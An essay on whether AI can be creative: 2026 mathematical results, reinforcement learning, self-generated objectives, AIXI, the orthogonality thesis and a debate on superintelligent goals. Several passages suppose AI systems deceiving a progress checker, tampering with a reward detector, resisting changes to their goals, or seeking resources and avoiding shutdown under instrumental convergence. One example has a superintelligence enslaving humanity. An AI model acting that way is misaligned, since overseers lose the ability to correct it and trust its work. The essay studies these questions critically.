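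The Jacobian conjecture was refuted by July, and the refutation is much easier to check. The conjecture concerns rules that turn several numbers into the same number of new ones using only addition and multiplication. It says that if such a rule stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another rule of this kind can undo it. A rule that meets the volume condition but sends two different inputs to the same output would refute it, and someone using Anthropic's Fable model found one with three variables. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Being able to check a rule quickly gives almost no help in choosing which rules to try, so that guidance probably came from what the model had learned.

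In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 problems. The papers solve 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. They include a complete proof for 42% in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Only 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples.

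An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. That leaves little time for a long selection process on each problem, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, which makes it hard to judge how much guidance people gave on the others. Human involvement also varies. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with internal Claude models.

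To measure overall progress, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI's successes are not limited to problems where it can search for a single exception.

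This count is good evidence of effectiveness, because the problems had resisted experts and a proof either works or doesn't. It cannot show whether AI is good at finding new questions, since a problem enters the ranking only after people have written about it. People often have to do more than write a question down. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who compiled a list of Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version of those Erdős had stated unclearly.

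### How original the proofs are

Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas in new ways, exploratory creativity searches within an established way of thinking, and transformational creativity changes that way of thinking. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025) found that AI methods for generating scientific ideas mostly stayed within combinatorial and exploratory creativity.

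Many of the October proofs fit the first kind. A favourite trick of the mathematician Roman Sauer is to replace a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports that the trick and two papers that use it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative. The model plainly depended on his work, but he had not seen that his work could solve these problems.

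The most striking paper in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues note that the proof introduces a new sieve (a technique for counting numbers such as primes), but that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. One mathematician they quote had thought that nobody would prove such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

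Some of the results also build on one another. The proof that settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, a question about which equations an algorithm can decide, relies on two other new theorems from the same release. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many more things with them.

These proofs are creative in the broad sense, since they are new and effective. Their heavy use of earlier work doesn't make them less creative, because human mathematicians also rely on earlier work. Sauer cites a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. But the proofs are not good evidence of what a fixed score could achieve on its own, because they draw on human writing, which is the product of brains and thousands of years of culture.

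### Whether reinforcement learning narrows a model

Training on a score might teach a model new abilities, or it might only help the model use what it had already learned from people more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by letting models attempt each problem many times and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

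Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises its chance on the first problem to 60% but lowers its chance on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 1% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model would solve each about 92% of the time. The trained model would almost always solve the first and never the second, so its average would be 50%.

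Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of mathematical problems, an original model with 32 billion adjustable numbers solved about nine percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied had made models more efficient but had not given them new ways to reason.

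A team at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025) after training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. It improved most on tasks where the original had been weakest. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may partly result from short training on a few kinds of problem.

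It is also hard to say when an ability is "already there". A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. In the same sense, the first program in Avida "contained" EQU, because a single copy with all the right errors could have produced it. Cumulative selection made EQU likely enough to appear in practice. Training that makes a one-in-a-billion success likely has done something similar, even if that success was always possible in principle.

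Narrowing the range of ideas can still harm a search. In some of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, runs that used only the strongest language models did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper, weaker one. The researchers suggest that the weaker model's ideas were worse on average but more varied. The 2026 proofs show that scored training is at least compatible with major discoveries, but not what the training added. Finding that out would require testing the same models on the same problems before and after training.

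### Research without a clear score

AI is much less impressive at research whose quality is hard to check than at mathematics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard it expects of its employees, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These results come from one organisation's test of its own kind of work.

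Cao and Yang (2026) offer an explanation in *Beyond Fixed Representations*. They think AI lacks a way to form concepts nobody has supplied (the "vocabulary gap") and a way to judge whether a new concept is worth keeping (the "verifier gap").

They count a concept as an advance for a family of tasks if it shortens the solutions, in total, by more than the length of its own definition, and also lets a search find some solutions that a search of the same size could not otherwise find. For example, a 40-symbol definition that shortens ten solutions from 30 symbols each to 15 meets the first condition, because the total falls from 300 symbols to 190, including the definition.

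The family of tasks, however, may be unknown in advance. The concept of entropy proved its value through theories and technologies that physicists developed later. A fixed test of usefulness could have rejected it too early, just as a test of intelligence could have rejected the flatworm. Cao and Yang therefore suggest that AI systems should keep some apparently useless concepts until their value becomes clear.

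Their paper, which appeared in July 2026, claims that no current system expands its own vocabulary without guidance. That claim now needs qualification, because one of the October proofs introduced a new sieve. But the sieve helped solve a problem people had already posed, and a proof could show at once that it worked. The verifier gap is the stronger part of their argument.

One way to narrow that gap is to have a language model judge the candidates. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one model to break a vague request into a checklist and another to decide which items each candidate met. The candidates that met the most items became parents. On a software development test, the method met 61.9% of requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best rival system. On two of the four tests, however, an AI judge also gave the final marks, so some of the improvement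 there may come from candidates scoring well with an AI judge without being better. A checklist also covers only qualities that a model can name beforehand, so it would not have helped anyone recognise the value of entropy.

### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and three colleagues proposed that maximising a reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce general intelligence. In one of their examples, an agent receives a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. The reward is simple, and the abilities come from how hard the world makes it to collect pebbles. The argument from brains has the same form, with reproduction in place of pebbles.

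Silver and colleagues did not guarantee that any learning algorithm would acquire these abilities in a reasonable time. An agent could also stop inventing while its reward kept rising. Once it had a machine that made round pebbles, for instance, it might build more copies of that machine, like Chaitin's programs that keep adding one.

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI requires open-endedness. They say a model trained once on a fixed dataset cannot keep producing things that are new to people who know the data, so it needs a way to keep generating new experience. They include reinforcement learning among the promising ways to achieve open-endedness, and one of their examples, AlphaGo, had a fixed reward, so their argument does not necessarily contradict *Reward is enough*.

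Silver and colleagues disagree with Hughes and colleagues mainly about where new tasks come from. Silver's group expects a rich world to supply them, as opponents do in hide-and-seek, while Hughes's group thinks the system will also have to find tasks that are new and still learnable. The mathematical results don't favor either view, because people supplied the tasks.

### Systems that evolve their own objectives

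In *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind describes a system that invents its own tasks. Each member of the system's population pairs a reward, written as a short program, with a policy, the behaviour that an agent learns from that reward. The system tests every policy on every reward. A pair survives only if its policy earns more on its own reward than any other policy does, and also beats random behaviour. One language model then looks for gaps in the population and proposes new objectives, and another turns the proposals into code.

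For a simulated two-legged body called Cheetah, the system created separate rewards for galloping backwards, crawling and jumping on the spot. In a playing-card environment, the objectives progressed from putting cards in ascending order to arranging them by spacing and divisibility. At one point, a single policy became so good at several objectives that it replaced the specialized policies, which made the population less varied. The language models then generated new combinations of rules, and the population became varied again.

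Averaged over four simulated environments, the final behaviours were 1.8 times as varied as those from a version without the planning model and 2.5 times as varied as those from a version that wrote each new reward from scratch. On ten card tasks fixed in advance, an agent that learned to choose among 15 of the evolved policies won about 62% of its comparisons with agents trained specially for each task. It needed half as much training on the task itself, not counting the work of evolving the policies.

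The objectives in Habitats therefore change, but the rule for survival is the same in every generation. This supports Hughes and colleagues' view that generating new tasks is useful, but it does not show that a process must give up a fixed selection criterion to generate them. Bolouri and colleagues do not claim unbounded open-endedness. Their environments are small, and the main runs lasted only 6 or 15 generations.

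The new objectives also depend heavily on what the language models already know. When Bolouri and colleagues kept the card world's rule for survival and changed only the language model, Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest of the three they tried, produced more than twice as much variety as Gemini 3.8 Flash.

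## Whether an agent with a fixed goal can be creative

Each policy in Habitats learned from one reward, and the system stayed varied by adding new rewards. A machine could instead keep a single goal forever and invent whatever it needs to reach it. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People disagree about whether such a machine could be inventive or whether so narrow a goal would keep it stupid.

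### From a process to an agent

The evolution of brains does not clearly show that an agent with a fixed goal, such as a paperclip maximiser, can be inventive. A simple fixed rule did lead to great inventiveness, but the creativity arose in the people that evolution produced, while the rule itself stayed the same.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish between what researchers hope a search will produce, the incentives they build into it, and the incentives of the agents it produces. They apply this to evolution by imagining that someone had used it to create beneficial intelligence. The built-in incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection to being intelligent or beneficial. The resulting agents were people, who can question their evolved drives and pursue justice or mathematics instead.

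Brains are therefore direct evidence that a fixed criterion can produce creative agents, but much weaker evidence that a creative agent can have a fixed goal, because no agent in this case has one. Selection also kept the flatworm's two-sided body without foresight, whereas an agent that wanted intelligence would have had to guess that such a body might lead to it.

The human case is also weak evidence that an agent with a fixed goal can't be creative. Yudkowsky gives reasons why no animal evolved to aim at fitness, but an engineer could still try to build a machine with one goal. People are creative and have no single fixed goal, but this doesn't show that the lack of one makes them creative.

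### Fluid concepts and fixed rules

One sceptic doubts that anyone could program a fixed goal into a generally intelligent machine. The sceptic draws on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that intelligence needs "fluid concepts" and creative analogies. Programmers probably can't write such fluidity by hand, so it would have to develop within the machine. A rigid rule would then have to control a mind whose concepts keep shifting, and that mind could ask what the rule was for and reinterpret it.

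The obvious reply is that people revise a goal only to serve a higher one. Someone who stops driving to work and starts cycling still wants to get to work. The sceptic answers that people's highest goals are the vaguest and easiest to change. For example, a woman may have little idea what she wants from life even when she knows exactly what she wants for lunch.

This describes people well, but a machine need not be organised the same way, and a flexible mind can have inflexible parts. The stronger part of the argument is about meaning. If a machine's understanding of the world changes enough, it may no longer be clear how its old goal applies. For example, a paperclip maximiser might have to decide whether a simulated paperclip counts, and the instruction to make paperclips would not settle this.

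Yudkowsky's essay *Lawful Creativity* argues that creativity does not require breaking every rule and is compatible with fixed ends. He argues that an idea is creatively surprising to someone if it ranks high in their preferences but they would reach it late in a search. An engineer used to horse-drawn carriages would expect a fire on board to destroy the vehicle, so an engine that burns fuel would surprise him. It would impress him because it still moves the vehicle, whereas an explosion would only confirm his reasons for using horses.

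The same holds when people replace their immediate aims. A hungry person might walk to a shop instead of driving, or grow vegetables instead of shopping. Deciding to starve would break one more rule, but Yudkowsky doesn't count it as a creative solution, because it doesn't solve the problem.

He is right that a creative act needs some standard of success, but it doesn't follow that all of a person's creative acts must share one standard. The child who moves from locks to codes to prime numbers has a standard at every stage. Deutsch, who thinks people choose their motives, could accept that.

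A fixed goal can also require constant change. A comment below *Lawful Creativity* suggests that a lasting preference could concern the whole history of the universe instead of a final state. For example, a machine's goal might always be to discover something it could not have predicted, which it could never achieve by repeating itself. A paperclip maximiser is more likely to stop inventing and build copies of its best factory, as the pebble collector might copy its machine.

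### The wand that makes gold

Another sceptic imagines a magic wand that turns every solid object it touches into gold, in any environment and despite any obstacle. The wand is extremely good at bringing about one result, but nobody would call it intelligent. The sceptic concludes that intelligence is more than the power to bring about results, and that a machine limited to making paperclips would be no more intelligent than the wand.

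The first conclusion is sound, but the comparison with the paperclip maximiser fails because the wand has only one method as well as one result. A paperclip maximiser might need to negotiate with a miner and design a furnace, and the wand can't do either. The sceptic objects that this assumes something with a single goal could acquire such general abilities, which is what the maximiser's defenders have to prove.

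People provide some evidence that an agent with a fixed goal could be creative. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong points out that someone with a gun to their head may work hard and cleverly on almost anything the gunman demands. The threat changes what they try to do without changing how intelligent they are. Armstrong proposes building both roles into one program. A simple part would check progress and punish failure, and an intelligent part would do the work to avoid punishment.

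This shows that a creative mind can apply itself to an arbitrary task. It is less convincing as a design for a creative mind with an arbitrary goal, because the intelligent part's actual goal is to avoid punishment, and it might find deceiving the checker easier than making paperclips. Armstrong expects that a human-like worker would soon adopt the task as its own goal, making the checker unnecessary. This is uncertain, because although people sometimes come to care about their jobs, they also quit them.

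### AIXI

Theorists can answer the sceptic more directly by defining an agent with one goal and unlimited flexibility. Marcus Hutter's AIXI receives observations and a numerical reward, and always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. It bases its expectations on every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. Each program starts with a weight of 1/2ⁿ, where n is its length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more.

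Suppose that only two programs fit what AIXI has seen, one of 10 bits and the other of 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. It must choose between two levers:

| | Reward if the 10-bit program is right | Reward if the 12-bit program is right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lever | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Right lever | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |

AIXI pulls the left lever. If it gets no reward, it rules out the shorter program and pulls the right lever from then on. This changes its beliefs and behaviour but not its goal. With richer observations, the same procedure could lead it to learn physics or languages, if that increased its reward.

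No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never stop. A variant called AIXI-tl limits the programs' length and running time, which makes it computable but still far too slow to use, since there are about 10³⁰¹ possible programs of exactly 1,000 bits. Proofs about AIXI, much like Chaitin's proofs about evolving programs, therefore apply to an ideal process that nobody could build.

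AIXI also leaves the fluid-concepts argument partly unanswered. It maximises a reward signal, so if its rewards came from a paperclip detector, it might tamper with the detector instead of making paperclips. Its simplest version also lacks a way to reflect on and rewrite itself, the ability the sceptic thinks would loosen an agent's goal. AIXI refutes the claim that a single goal is by definition incompatible with general problem-solving, but the sceptic with the wand accepted that paperclip maximisers might be possible in principle and denied only that practical AI would resemble them.

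### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom called the general claim the orthogonality thesis. According to the thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake.

Armstrong notes in *General purpose intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal took five planets' worth of material to write down could hardly function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use.

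Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis for the remaining goals must make an extraordinary claim, that there is some goal no efficient machine could have, even if a whole society spent a million years and vast resources trying to build one. He finds it still less likely that all superintelligent machines would converge on a few goals, because designers who foresaw this would try to prevent it. He quotes a commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it began feeding the hungry. These arguments put the burden of proof on the deniers, which seems fair, but they don't show that every goal on his list is achievable.

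Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Neither is a prediction about what AI companies will build, but people often draw such a prediction from them:

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Weak form: some possible agent intelligently pursues any achievable goal | An achievable goal that no intelligent agent could have |
| Strong form: the agent need be no more complicated or inefficient than the goal itself requires | A goal that makes its holder worse at working out how to achieve it |
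| Prediction: real training will produce machines whose goals have little to do with their intelligence | Evidence that more capable machines tend towards particular goals |

To support the strong form, Yudkowsky asks what people would do if aliens offered them a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty thinking about how to make them. They would still remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it led to better factories. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way, so it would not need a separate love of science.

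Stanley's work suggests that an agent that did research only for the sake of paperclips might neglect stepping stones such as vacuum tubes. But the agent could learn this too and use something like novelty search. It could set aside resources for exploring whatever seemed new, because it expected some discoveries to help eventually. It would still have to judge how much exploration was worthwhile, and nobody knows whether it would do this as well as an agent that valued exploration for its own sake.

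Yudkowsky also explains why an intelligent agent might keep its goal even when it could change that goal. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he judges the pill by his present values and expects it to lead to murders. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to become a stamp collector for the same reason. The argument applies to changes the agent can foresee and reject, but not to changes that happen gradually through learning, or to cases where the goal is so vague that the agent can't tell whether a new interpretation would conflict with it.

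### Whether competition favours intelligent goals

People often infer the prediction from the thesis. In one informal online poll, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implied that intelligence and final goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that this confusion leads people to exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Proving that paperclip maximisers are possible doesn't show how common they will be, just as proving that someone could throw a hundred heads in a row doesn't show how often that will happen.

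A blogger who writes as Lumpenspace argued against the prediction in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026). Lumpenspace accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't guarantee human morality, but denies that an intelligence which reflects on and improves itself will stay attached to a trivial goal it acquired in training. Such an agent would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics improved, and resist changes that would make it more adaptable. Lumpenspace expects it to lose to rivals that value intelligence and wider options for their own sake and have no such burden.

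The post draws on evolution to argue that, in the long run, selection should favour minds that value intelligence itself, because intelligence helps in many ways of life while a trait like claws helps in only some. Human drives have also broadened as people learned more, so that the urge to explore the next valley has become a desire to map the radiation left over from the early universe.

Several critics replied that the post does not address the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what a skilled designer could build, perhaps in a world with no competitors. Lumpenspace had already granted that paperclip maximisers are possible, so this dispute is partly about the meaning of "strong". Other objections were to the prediction itself. One commenter pointed to ants, which thrive because they fit their surroundings closely, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete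 a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change their environment faster than ants could adapt.

The history of life fits the commenter's view better. Insects vastly outnumber large-brained animals, and selection has favoured large brains only where their benefits outweighed the energy they used. Even in humans, curiosity is one of many drives that selection produced. The argument about translation is also weaker than it looks, because a machine that valued intelligence would have to keep deciding what counted as intelligence, which seems no easier than recognising paperclips.

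A paperclip maximiser could avoid most of the disadvantage by spending billions of years becoming more intelligent and starting on the paperclips near the end of the universe. Until then it would behave much like a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake. Lumpenspace calls another possibility the strongest objection: a machine with a trivial goal might win early and eliminate its competitors. Lumpenspace replies that, to keep control, the machine would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for unknown threats. Those tasks would keep it intelligent but give it no clear reason to abandon its goal.

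In a later debate with Shapira, Lumpenspace said that a new intelligence "will not have boring goals". The post's arguments give some reason to expect goals to change as machines learn, as human aims have, but much less reason to expect those changes to lead towards intelligence in particular.

### Predicting results without predicting moves

A creative agent's behaviour is hard to predict, but the agent can still have a fixed goal. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't tell which way the car will turn at any junction, but can be confident that it will reach the airport. This confidence requires knowing that the friend wants to get there and can find the way.

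Suppose the chess program Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and a weak player thinks each equally likely. *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using the player's probabilities. In any position, the player has the same expectations about both programs' next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while a strange move by Deep Blue probably has an advantage the player missed.

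These beliefs are compatible only because the player can't work out how all the possible games would continue. People can learn perfect play in noughts and crosses, and then an expert can't surprise them with a better move.

A fixed goal can therefore make an agent's results more predictable while its methods remain surprising. The results of natural selection are much less predictable. A biologist who knows the criterion can expect organisms to be good at surviving and breeding where they live, but can't name a specific destination like the airport.

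The method also depends on knowing how competent the agent is at the task. A reader can be fairly sure that an experienced novelist will finish her next book, even before she has worked out the plot. The same confidence would not be justified for a task that requires kinds of knowledge nobody has yet. Stanley and Shapira's dispute about building a computer in 1844 depended on whether a superintelligence would be competent at such a task.

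### Stanley's superintelligence with interests

In the Doom Debates episode, Stanley went further and predicted that a superintelligence would have interests rather than organise itself around goals. He thinks human intelligence is distinctive for its creativity, so a superintelligence would have to be open-ended too. In his view, it would understand that nobody can foresee which stepping stones lead to a distant result, so it would not waste time setting ambitious goals and pursuing them directly.

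Shapira asked whether a machine could be open-ended and also much better than people at achieving goals. Stanley granted that people are better at this than chimpanzees, but called it unimportant. He did not think AI would come to dominate people in this respect, and said humans might already be near the limit. AI's results in 2026 make that hard to believe, at least for mathematics, where it has reached goals that experts had failed to reach for decades. Stanley could answer that many of the proofs combined methods people had already developed, so the stepping stones were in place.

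They also disagreed about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. Stanley doubted this would apply to a superintelligence. Shapira imagined one that became interested in going to Pluto and enslaved humanity to get there. Stanley replied that it would have many other interests, and would lose too many opportunities to pursue them if it took such an extreme step.

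This is a reasonable point about a person with limited time, but a superintelligence could do many things at once. Its interests might also need the same resources. A machine that wanted to visit Pluto, study particle physics and compose music would have three reasons to acquire more energy and computers and to avoid being switched off. Having many interests may make it less likely to sacrifice everything for one of them, but that doesn't protect people who are in the way of all of them.

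Stanley doesn't claim that an open-ended machine would be safe. He thinks both sides of the debate about AI risk have prepared for a machine that pursues a goal too single-mindedly and neglected one that keeps moving on to things nobody considered. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a similar problem with open-ended search. They compare a society where scientists study whatever they like and share everything with one where a central agency controls their work. The free society would probably discover more, including weapons it would regret. They also believe that much of what people value, such as love and justice, depends on humans having outgrown the imperative to reproduce, so they suggest that researchers may sometimes want machines to outgrow their training. But people judge that history by human values, and a machine that outgrew its training might adopt values people would hate.

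When Shapira pressed him for a policy, Stanley tentatively suggested that people should have to approve a superintelligence's major decisions, perhaps forever. His own view of discovery makes this difficult, because if nobody can foresee where a stepping stone will lead, the people giving approval can't either. They could refuse a request for half the world's electricity, but they might see no reason to refuse a small experiment that eventually mattered more.
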